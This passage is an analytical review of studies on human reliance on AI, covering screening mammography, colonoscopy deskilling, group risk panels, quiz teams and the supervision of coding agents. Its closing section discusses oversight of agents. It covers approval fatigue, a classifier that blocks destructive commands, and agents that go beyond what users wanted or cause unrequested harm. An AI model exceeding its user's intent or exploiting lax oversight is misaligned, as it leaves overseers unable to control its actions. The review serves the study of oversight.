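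Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The finding that AI did not raise recalls therefore depends on the statistical model. Eisemann and colleagues tested the model with a fake intervention that should have had no effect, and the estimated effect was close to zero. But the interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so the main estimate of 17.6% more cancers could still be moderately biased.

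### Was the shorter look complacent?

Radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms with a "normal" tag and 67 seconds on the others. The study measured reading times only in the AI group, so it can't show whether the tag made radiologists hurry or whether these images were easier anyway.

If the radiologists did hurry, it may have been reasonable, because they found only 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group. Reading all of these once at 39 seconds each takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer. The same calculation for the other mammograms gives a little over one hour per cancer. By calculation, selective automation, in which the AI clears the tagged cases alone, would have cut readings by 57% and kept almost all of the improvement in detection.

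However, the 20 cancers include only detected cancers. If the tag made radiologists less careful, they would have found fewer cancers among the tagged cases, and the tag would look more trustworthy than it was. Cancers that appear later in women with a "normal" tag would be a better test.

Neither screening study can show whether its rules reduced complacency. Each compared a whole system with ordinary reading, so its results combine the effects of the AI's accuracy, the order of information and the number of readers. To isolate the effect of the rules, a trial would have to give every group the same AI and vary, for example, whether the AI's marks appear before or after the radiologist's search. It would also have to measure how often radiologists catch cancers that the AI misses.

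As with the robot that inspected circuit boards, AI can improve the overall result even when people become complacent. Suppose an AI marks 90 out of 100 cancers and radiologists confirm 95% of those. If they find only 39% of the ten it misses, as in the eye-tracking study, they find about 89 in total. Without the AI, radiologists who find 71% of cancers would find 71. Radiologists using the AI therefore find about 18 more, even though they are worse at finding the cancers it misses. Removing the complacency entirely would add only about three.

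### Colonoscopy: doctors who used advice selectively

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can draw a box around a possible growth on the live video, and some systems also predict whether it is an adenoma.

*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) tested whether AI helps doctors diagnose growths seen during colonoscopy. Twenty-one doctors from five countries diagnosed the growths in 504 short videos. At least two weeks later, they reviewed the same videos with an AI's diagnosis on the screen, and their accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%.

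The researchers found that correct advice affected the doctors more than wrong advice did. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong advice multiplied them by 0.54. For a doctor who would otherwise diagnose a growth correctly 75% of the time (odds of three to one), correct advice would raise accuracy to about 91%, and wrong advice would lower it to about 62%.

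Doctors seem to have managed this by judging how sure the AI was. The system displayed no confidence score, but its diagnosis could change from one video frame to the next or disappear. Doctors treated this as hesitation, much as they might with a colleague. The AI was right 91% of the time when they thought its confidence was very high and 67% when they thought it was very low. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 89% of the time if they thought its confidence was very high and 28% if they thought it was very low. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had good resolution.

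Reverberi and colleagues write that the doctors and the AI together outperformed either alone, but this depends on how one counts the cases where the AI was undecided. If these count as errors, as they did for the doctors, the AI scored 72.9% by the doctors' interpretation of its output and 79.3% by an automatic interpretation. If they are left out, the AI scored about 85%, better than the doctors did with its help.

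Experts gained less from the AI than beginners did and lost more when it was wrong, unlike the radiologists in the 2023 experiment. The experts were especially willing to accept a mistaken adenoma diagnosis. This may be caution, since leaving a dangerous growth in place is usually worse than removing a harmless one.

Every doctor in the study worked without advice first, so practice could account for part of the improvement. The doctors also worked at their own pace on videos where a box already surrounded the growth. Because they never had to find a growth themselves, the study could not show whether doctors search less when they have AI assistance, which would require a study of detection.

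### Detection after the AI was switched off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detection at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI that marked possible growths, and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

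Before AI was introduced, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the same doctors found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Budzyń and colleagues call this deskilling, the loss of a skill through using automation. It differs from complacency in the usual sense because the doctors had no AI to rely on during those days. But three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. In the news report *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), the researchers suggest that doctors may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without the AI. A habit of searching less carefully might be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill,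 but the study can't distinguish the two.

The study also can't establish that the AI caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for sex and for age above or below 60. However, the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible.

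Workload may have been one such change. The study included 795 colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from afterwards, with and without AI, even though it left out the first 100 at each clinic. If the doctors were much busier, they may have had less time to search.

The medical importance of the fall is uncertain too. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. They may have missed mostly small growths.

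### Later evidence on skill loss

*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes a more reassuring study from Japan. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, and found that detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, while weaker ones did not change. But the study covered only one centre, and the research team included developers of the AI.

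*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter from February 2026, interprets the same data differently. The group without AI had more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths, and argues that the differences are too large to be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that doctors used the AI less often for patients who were already likely to have cancer, and that matching did not remove this difference.

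Outside medicine, Lenharo describes accountants who had used an automated system, though not an AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant later scored 50% on a quiz about the work, compared with 67% for the others. Learning less from new work is a different problem from losing an old skill, and it probably matters most for trainees.

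If using AI weakens doctors' unaided performance, some trials have overstated its benefits. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 points. Suppose the doctors in the comparison groups had also used AI on other days, which had lowered their unaided rate by six points. The gain over doctors who had never used AI would be about two points. A clinic that used AI part of the time would need it for about three-quarters of its colonoscopies to match its detection rate from before it adopted AI.

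The same question arises for MASAI, where the same 16 radiologists read mammograms both with and without AI. Among the first 80,000 women, according to Sánchez, they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting these from the full results gives rates of about 7.2 and 4.5 among the remaining 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the AI and trusting it more. The figures would also fit a decline in how well radiologists read without AI, but the later rates are based on only about 94 and 58 cancers, so the change could be due to chance.

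In the flight-simulator experiments, temporarily handing a task back to people improved their monitoring. The Polish clinics alternated between days with and without AI, but unaided detection still fell. Regular unaided work may therefore not be enough to preserve a skill, although it does let a clinic measure it. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Lenharo that deskilling does not yet have an established solution. Researchers could better test whether deskilling occurs by introducing AI at randomly chosen clinics first and comparing unaided detection there with detection at clinics still waiting for AI.

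## Groups that consult an AI together: risk panels and quiz teams

In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists could take a difficult mammogram to a meeting and decide on it together. Juries, parole boards and hiring committees make most of their decisions this way. A discussion lets people change each other's minds, unlike the confirmation tree, which combines separate judgements by a fixed rule. One member can point out an AI mistake the others missed, or talk them out of a correct answer.

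### Panels that predicted reoffending

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of groups and individuals. In the study, 326 online workers predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, they saw eight facts, such as age, race and criminal record, and a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that Florida and other US states have used.

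Of these workers, 93 decided alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups, which discussed each case in a chatroom until everyone chose the same answer. The researchers planned groups of three, but the groups averaged about 2.5 people, presumably because the software removed anyone who stopped taking part. Everyone first practised on eight defendants and learned what had happened to each one. They then judged six more, earning 40 cents for each correct prediction.

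Groups were not significantly more accurate than individuals. They followed COMPAS more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they had less under-reliance but more over-reliance. These two changes nearly cancelled out because COMPAS was right about only 17 of the 30 defendants in the pool. With a more accurate AI, following it more often would have raised the groups' accuracy.

Chiang and colleagues found in the chat logs that group members used COMPAS's prediction as a starting point for their own opinions and as a tiebreaker when they disagreed. Majority voting may also have made the groups more likely to accept the prediction. If each of three people would accept the AI's answer 70% of the time, a majority of them would accept it 78% of the time, even if nobody influenced anyone else.

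Groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled COMPAS, perhaps because overruling it required everyone to agree. Groups whose members had weighed race and the seriousness of the charge differently in an earlier exercise relied on COMPAS less than like-minded groups did, but were no more accurate. Diversity seems to have made them more sceptical without helping them spot errors.

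The comparison has some flaws. Anyone who waited more than five minutes for teammates had to work alone, so people were not assigned to the two conditions entirely at random. Group members also saw the AI's prediction before committing to their own, so it could easily have influenced their discussion.

### An AI as devil's advocate

One traditional remedy for hasty agreement is a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. The arguments can sound insincere, and the member may worry about annoying the group. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the same research team gave the job to GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old.

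In this study, 350 people in 120 groups made their own predictions about reoffending before seeing the AI's. They then discussed the case, could change their minds, and decided by majority vote. The researchers had deliberately trained the AI on data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences. In the scored cases, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others. During practice, participants had seen it get 75% of cases right, but none of those cases involved Black defendants with few previous offences.

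Some groups had no devil's advocate. The rest had one of four versions, which differed in what the language model argued against and when.

| The devil's advocate argued against | Three short objections at the start | Replies throughout the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's prediction | Slightly more reliance on correct predictions (p = 0.062) | Higher accuracy (p = 0.047) |
| The group's initial majority | No significant effect | No significant effect |

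In the version that improved accuracy, the language model assessed after each chat message whether the writer was analysing the case and, if so, whether they agreed with the AI. It challenged their reasoning only after that.

This devil's advocate changed decisions as well as the discussion, but its effect on decisions was small and uncertain. Accuracy rose by 0.135 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.269. For a yes-or-no outcome, that rise is at most about seven percentage points, or half a case out of eight. With four versions tested, there was also a nearly one-in-five chance that at least one would reach significance by luck. More worryingly, accuracy improved mainly for the kinds of defendants the AI had trained on, and less where the AI was weakest and groups most needed to doubt it.

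People who used the most effective version gave the lowest ratings of their own performance and teamwork. A manager who judged the tool by a satisfaction survey might therefore drop the only version that seemed to help.

Studies of AI in group discussions since then have often measured outcomes other than whether groups follow bad advice. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) examined an AI devil's advocate in groups where some members had more power than others. It measured whether people felt safe to speak, whether they expressed their opinions and how satisfied they were. These outcomes matter, but a group whose members voice their objections can still follow bad advice.

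*Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in child protection in which teams of professionals used an algorithm successfully, and suggests that working in teams may have helped. But nobody in the experiment decided alone, so the researchers could only compare days with larger and smaller teams. This is weak evidence because those days may also have differed in other ways, such as how busy or difficult they were.

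### A quiz with AI teammates

A group can consult an AI before or after its members talk among themselves. Natali (2026) calls these orders "AI-first" and "group-first" and treats the choice between them as something to test. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent study of groups, used the group-first order. In it, 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 matches, each time with two AI teammates.

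Participants in an open competition had built the 16 available AIs, using models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Teams knew the AIs only by nickname and picked two before each round or match, based on what they had seen so far. The quiz had two kinds of question, each involving a different decision about reliance.

The first kind was a race in which a moderator read out clues that became gradually easier, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned ten points, while a wrong one could lose the team five and shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could not inspect an AI's answer before it counted, but they could mute the AI for the rest of the match. This is delegation, because the team decides whether to let the AI act without knowing what it will do.

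The team that won the race then got a three-part bonus question. The players first agreed on an answer without AI help. They then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each AI, including any they had muted, and gave a final answer. This is adoption, because the team sees the AIs' suggestions before deciding.

### When teams muted an AI

In one match, an AI interrupted a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the AI. As in the experiments on algorithm aversion, a single absurd mistake can make people stop relying on a machine. But distrust was often justified here, since the AIs were wrong in 29.4% of their interruptions, compared with 20.0% for the humans.

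Gor and colleagues estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. Together these teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily. These are estimates because nobody can know whether a human would have answered after a muted AI stayed silent.

Teams rarely muted the AI at the right time. They muted it too late in 73% of cases, usually after it had already lost them points, and too early in 18%. The early mutings missed the best moment by an average of 9.8 questions out of 20, so under-reliance was less common than over-reliance but larger when it happened. The paper also reports that teams muted the AI an average of 3.4 questions too early. That cannot be right if most mutings came too late, because the early ones would shift the average by less than two questions.

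### How often teams missed good advice

On the bonus questions, people and AI did much better together than apart.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The team, before seeing the AIs' answers | 42.8% |
| One of its two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of its two AIs on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

This is an unusually good result, given that human-AI combinations in the 2024 meta-analysis tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger side. Several features of the quiz favoured it. The players were experts, saw how their AIs performed and had time to learn from it. The question writers deliberately chose material that would trip up people and AIs in different ways, so the two sides had complementary strengths. The best AIs scored about 80% on the question set by themselves, so a team with free use of one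 might have gained little by discussing its answers.

Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of 998 opportunities to correct a wrong first answer when an AI had the right one, and that the AIs misled them in 1.7% of 666 cases in which their first answer was right. These two totals add up to 1,664, but the study reports only 1,440 bonus decisions and does not explain the difference. The version published in conference proceedings gives slightly lower rates, 3.7% and 1.5%.

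Both rates overstate how well the teams judged advice. In 820 of the 998 opportunities, the team was unsure of its answer or had none. Accepting a suggestion then carries no penalty, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. Teams missed only 1.1% of these opportunities, compared with 16.9% when they were confident.

In 604 of the 666 cases where a team started out right, at least one AI had given the same answer, so the team had little reason to change its mind. In the 62 cases where neither AI agreed with the team, teams abandoned their correct answer 12.9% of the time.

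### Overconfidence and a second wrong opinion

The missed opportunities depended on how confident the team was and whether one of its AIs had made the same mistake. A researcher judged that confidence from video recordings.

| | Neither AI shared the team's wrong answer | One AI shared it and the other was right |
|---|---|---|
| Team unsure | Missed 0.7% of 810 | Missed 30.0% of 10 |
| Team confident | Missed 8.3% of 157 | Missed 81.0% of 21 |

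When one AI repeated the team's mistake, teams missed the right answer in 20 of 31 cases, or 64.5%. These 31 cases made up 3% of the opportunities but produced half of all misses. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. They add that strong teams are especially prone to it because expertise makes them overconfident. But that claim is hard to test with only nine teams, and they also report that highly skilled players were better calibrated than weaker ones.

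Keeping an answer that one AI supports may also be more sensible than it looks. The published counts imply that when a team was right and exactly one AI agreed with it, which happened at least 183 times, the team almost always kept its answer. The team was wrong and the other AI right 31 times. The two situations look the same to the team. A team that always kept its answer would be right about six times as often as it was wrong, so the 64.5% miss rate partly reflects a habit that usually leads to the right answer. As with Moray and Inagaki's objection to counting missed failures, a high miss rate does not by itself prove that people reasoned badly.

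A team can do better than this habit only by examining the AIs' reasons. In one match, one AI agreed with the players at 95% confidence, while the other offered a different answer at 80%. The players read both explanations, noticed that the second AI had cited the wording of the question, and switched to its answer, which was correct. Teams were about 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues, although the AIs may have cited clues more often on easier questions.

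Confidence scores were less useful, at least across different AIs. Teams chose between conflicting answers mainly by stated confidence in only about 11 cases, and they were right in about half of them. They relied on their own knowledge of the subject much more often, and when they did, they were right 91% of the time.

Teams seem to have improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27% of the time early on and 75% of the time in later rounds. But each round had a different theme, so some of the change may come from the topics.

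### Letting an algorithm choose the helper

The quiz teams had to learn which AI was good at what. Psychologists call a group's shared knowledge of who knows what its "transactive memory". In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) describe it as one of the main ways effective teams divide their work. An algorithm could instead keep track of who knows what and show people whom to ask.

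In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tested this on people working alone. Participants answered 60 multiple-choice mathematics questions at three levels. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to either the language model Llama 3 or a simulated person with the average accuracy of earlier participants.

The algorithm kept a running estimate of each participant's accuracy at each level. For elementary questions it began as if the participant had answered four out of five correctly. A correct answer raised this to five out of six, and a wrong one lowered it to four out of six. The algorithm compared the estimate with the helpers' known accuracy, took their cost into account, and recommended a choice. In a stricter version, anyone who got a question wrong had to hand over the next one at that level.

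Each condition had 20 participants. Those in an earlier group with no helpers scored 59.3%.

| | Had to accept the helper's answer | Could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants chose for themselves | 58.1% | 61.6% |
| The algorithm recommended a choice | 61.4% | 61.5% |
| The algorithm also forced a handover after each error | 65.2% | 66.3% |

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that people choose poorly among helpers and that orchestration improves their performance. The results are in that direction, but the evidence is weak. The largest gain from orchestration, from 58.1% to 65.2%, has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so it could be due to chance. The drop from 59.3% to 58.1% when people gained access to helpers is even smaller.

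The scoring makes the participants' choices even harder to interpret. Participants earned ten points for a correct answer, but lost three for asking the AI and seven for asking the simulated person. The next table gives the average points per question for a typical participant.

| Level | Answering alone | Asking the AI | Asking the simulated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 8.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
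| High school | 5.5 | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| College | 4.4 | 2.1 | −2.6 |

A typical participant would have earned the most points by never asking for help. On college questions, even a blind guess among four options would have earned 2.5 points on average, more than asking the AI. Refusing help was therefore a good decision under the rules of the game, even if it lowered a participant's accuracy. Those who did ask may have wanted to save effort. One wrote that solving the questions would take time, so "I just end up using the AI or human".

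The best scores are also hard to explain by better choices of helper alone. Sending every question to whichever helper was more accurate at that level would have given a score of about 62%. Participants who were forced to hand over questions scored higher, perhaps because the rule applied mainly to those who were struggling, or because, as Bhatt and colleagues suggest, it made people more alert.

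Orchestration of this kind mostly bypasses trust. If it had taught people whom to rely on, the recommendations should have helped those who were free to override the helpers, but they made no difference. Only requiring people to hand over questions seemed to help, and that changes reliance whatever people believe. Some participants resented having to hand over questions they could answer. Their resentment was justified, because one slip on an elementary question could force someone who was nearly always right to accept an answer from an AI that was right 62% of the time. To find out whether people had learned anything, the researchers would have had to remove the algorithm and see whether participants then chose better.

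Bypassing trust may be acceptable if an organisation cares only about the number of right answers. But Bhatt and colleagues also show that orchestration has little to offer when the helpers are similar. They measure its potential as

accuracy with the best possible choices ÷ accuracy with random choices.

With two helpers as accurate as those in the experiment, this ratio is 62% divided by 56%, or about 1.1. Even a perfect algorithm would produce only about one-tenth more correct answers than choosing between the helpers at random.

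### When talking helps

Discussion can produce an answer that nobody had at the start, while a vote can only choose among existing answers. When their own first answer and both AIs' answers were wrong, the quiz teams still found the right answer 5.5% of the time. They may have combined clues from several explanations, or remembered something after seeing others' suggestions. The study had no solo players for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this came from discussion.

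Discussion can also spread what one person has noticed. Suppose an AI makes an error that each of three people has a 40% chance of spotting.

| How the three people decide | Chance of rejecting the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 40% |
| Majority vote without discussion | 35% |
| Anyone who spots the error can prove it to the others | 78% |
| Anyone who misses the error persuades the others that the AI is right | 6% |

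A group can do far better or far worse than one person, depending on which arguments persuade its members. A quiz player who remembers a fact or points to a clue can often show the others that an answer fits. Members of a risk panel can't prove to each other that a particular defendant will reoffend, so they have little to go on except how confident each member is, how many agree, and what the AI predicts. This may be why the panels came to rely more on the AI without becoming more accurate, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

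When a group sees the AI's recommendation probably matters too. Chen and colleagues note that groups tend to dwell on information that all members share, neglect what only one member knows, and agree too early. Some members also keep quiet because they fear being judged. If the recommendation is on everyone's screen from the start, the group may dwell on it and neglect a doubt that only one member has.

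Asking each member to write down an answer before seeing the AI's or anyone else's would record that doubt. The quiz study recorded only the team's joint answer before it saw the AI's, so if the others talked a player out of the right answer, the team was counted as initially wrong. With individual answers, an organisation could count how often discussion corrected a wrong majority and how often it led the group to reject a member's right answer.

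## Supervising software agents, and agents that check each other

Unlike the AIs in the quiz and on the risk panels, which gave people answers to judge, a software agent takes actions. To fix one bug, a coding agent may read dozens of files, run commands, rewrite part of a program and test it, and any of these steps can go wrong. Its supervisor has to decide which steps to look at and when.

People commonly supervise an agent in one of three ways. They can approve each action before the agent takes it. This can prevent harm, but a long task may need hundreds of approvals, each showing only a fragment of the work. They can instead approve a plan for the whole task, which takes one decision, but the agent may still carry out a good plan badly. Or they can let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This takes the least effort and suits mistakes that are easy to notice and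 undo, but it may come too late to stop a quick, irreversible action such as deleting a database.

A user can supervise some of an agent's actions more closely than others. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives the example of a user who always lets the agent read a calendar but wants to approve every invitation before the agent sends it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that how much freedom an agent gets is a design decision, separate from how capable it is.

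### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users click by reflex. The rate alone can't show this. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and five of the commands are dangerous.

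| Reviewer | Dangerous commands rejected (of 5) | Safe commands rejected (of 995) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, and also rejects some harmless but unwanted commands | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% of commands at random | 0.15 | 30 | 97% |

The two reviewers look the same in the company's records. A rise in approvals from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because users could have become careless or the agent could have made fewer foolish requests. Cursor's *Auto-review*, about another coding tool, gives some idea of how often an action should be refused. The tool's automatic reviewer sees only actions that need some judgement, and it blocks about 4% of them.

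Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they push back when the question interests them. But people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure isn't evidence that they are good at finding errors in plans.

Many users have also stopped the requests from appearing. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Approval rates can't measure complacency in these cases, because users aren't asked to approve the commands.

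### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how supervision changes as people get used to Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. A turn is the stretch of work that the agent does after an instruction.

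Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user who approves every step can stop a bad one at the prompt, so rarely has to interrupt. An experienced user gets no prompts and has to interrupt the agent while it is working. Suppose ten turns in every 100 go wrong. If a new user stops five at a prompt and interrupts the other five, while an experienced user interrupts nine, the experienced user interrupts more often but corrects almost as many errors.

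That explanation is plausible, but the same figures would also fit experienced users leaving many errors uncorrected. If they give the agent harder work, 20 turns in 100 might go wrong, and nine interruptions would leave more than half of those uncorrected. Neither rate includes errors that nobody noticed. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to continue, so part of the difference may have existed from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caveat that Claude Code required approval of each action by default. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from people who always wanted the agent to have more independence and eventually changed the setting.

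The agent does some of the supervising itself by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to CFA UK's copy of the main findings of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. Like a confidence threshold, asking questions doesn't help when the agent is confidently wrong.

### A test with dangerous commands

Testing whether people read permission requests requires planting a bad one. For its August article, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.

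The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

This is much better evidence of poor checking than the approval rate is. Testers' rejection rate also fell within sessions, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. If slower, more careful testers tended to see fewer requests, some of that fall would reflect which testers reached 50 requests rather than the effect of repeated requests. But even early in a session, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so most of the failure was present before a long run of requests could have tired them.

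The published counts also allow a check on the orchestration framework's concurrence requirement, under which a critical action needs more than one party's approval. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the person caught only six of those. If people's misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Requiring both to approve would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. Adding a person who barely reads the request gives almost no extra protection, but the organisation might believe that it has two checks.

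These figures warrant caution. Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans for individuals and small teams. The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment and may have assumed that nothing there could do damage. The article also does not report how many safe commands they rejected, so it measures over-reliance but not under-reliance. Anthropic's earlier article reports both kinds of error for the classifier. An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

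Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people doing risky work may have preferred to approve each step. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This makes sense if they read each request carefully, but they may not do so after clicking through 50 routine ones.

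Automatic checking could reduce that problem, since it leaves fewer requests for people to review. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Nobody has yet published a test of whether people read these rarer requests more carefully, or whether they watch the agent less because they know a classifier is checking it.

### When people edited the agent's plan

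Human judgement seems more useful for reviewing plans than single commands. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online workers and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than today's. The agent wrote a numbered plan for an everyday task, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated bank, travel site or similar service.

Some participants could only accept the plan, while others could add, delete, split or rewrite steps. Some then watched the agent carry out the plan, while others approved each action, gave feedback or specified a different one. Combining these conditions gave four groups, and the table shows how often each ended with a correct result.

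| Task and quality of the agent's plan | No involvement | Edited the plan | Supervised the actions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card repayment (flawed) | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair booking (flawed) | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms (good) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flight (good) | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
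| Trip to Japan (good) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing helped significantly with the currency trades. The agent had put both trades into one step, and because it took only one action per step, it always missed a trade unless someone split the step, which few people did. Editing significantly harmed the alarm task, where the original plan was right. Across all tasks, people who could edit plans made them slightly worse on average, and plans got worse in all three tasks that started with good ones.

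This is the same trade-off as with forcing steps. On average, editing raised accuracy by about 12 points on the currency task and lowered it by about 14 on the alarm task. If those two tasks were typical, letting people edit would raise accuracy overall only if flawed plans outnumbered good ones. They may not be typical, and a programmer reviewing a plan for their own project knows far more about it than these participants knew about the agent's format. Still, as agents get better at planning, more of the plans people edit will be good ones that editing could make worse.

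Supervising the agent's actions helped with the trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and a person who compared the itinerary with the request could correct the choice. However, none of the differences in average accuracy was significant, and people who took part in planning or execution reported a heavier mental load and less confidence.

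He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated the plans themselves and counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. Trust was calibrated in about half of the cases in every group, and involvement made no overall difference. The published averages imply that participants who couldn't edit trusted 87% of the good plans and 87% of the flawed ones, so their trust had no resolution in Lee and See's sense.

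But the measure is unfair to the participants. The credit card plan was flawed by the researchers' standard, yet it produced the right result 78% of the time without any help. In that group, 79% of participants trusted the plan, which looks like good judgement, but the study scored them as miscalibrated. Conversely, people who trusted the plan for the trip to Japan counted as calibrated, although the agent failed 94% of the time.

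He and colleagues also asked participants about their trust in the execution and compared the answers with what the agent had done. These answers give stronger evidence of over-trust. When the agent booked the trip automatically, at least 57% of participants trusted a result that was wrong. Involvement did not significantly improve this kind of trust either. He and colleagues suggest that well-organised plans look convincing whether or not they are right, and that people should see the predicted action beside each step while they can still change the plan.

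### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that such failures are a product of how companies build and deploy agents. Theirs is a position paper with no new data. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal and at the same time judge every step for accuracy, safety and side effects.
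2. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them.
3. Users therefore fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right if it passes its tests.
4. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill and the awareness of the situation that they would need to step in.

They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". It extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.

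Software agents add a feedback loop, because developers often treat approval as a sign of success and use it to train or evaluate them. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will push the next version of the agent towards confident, simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thought.

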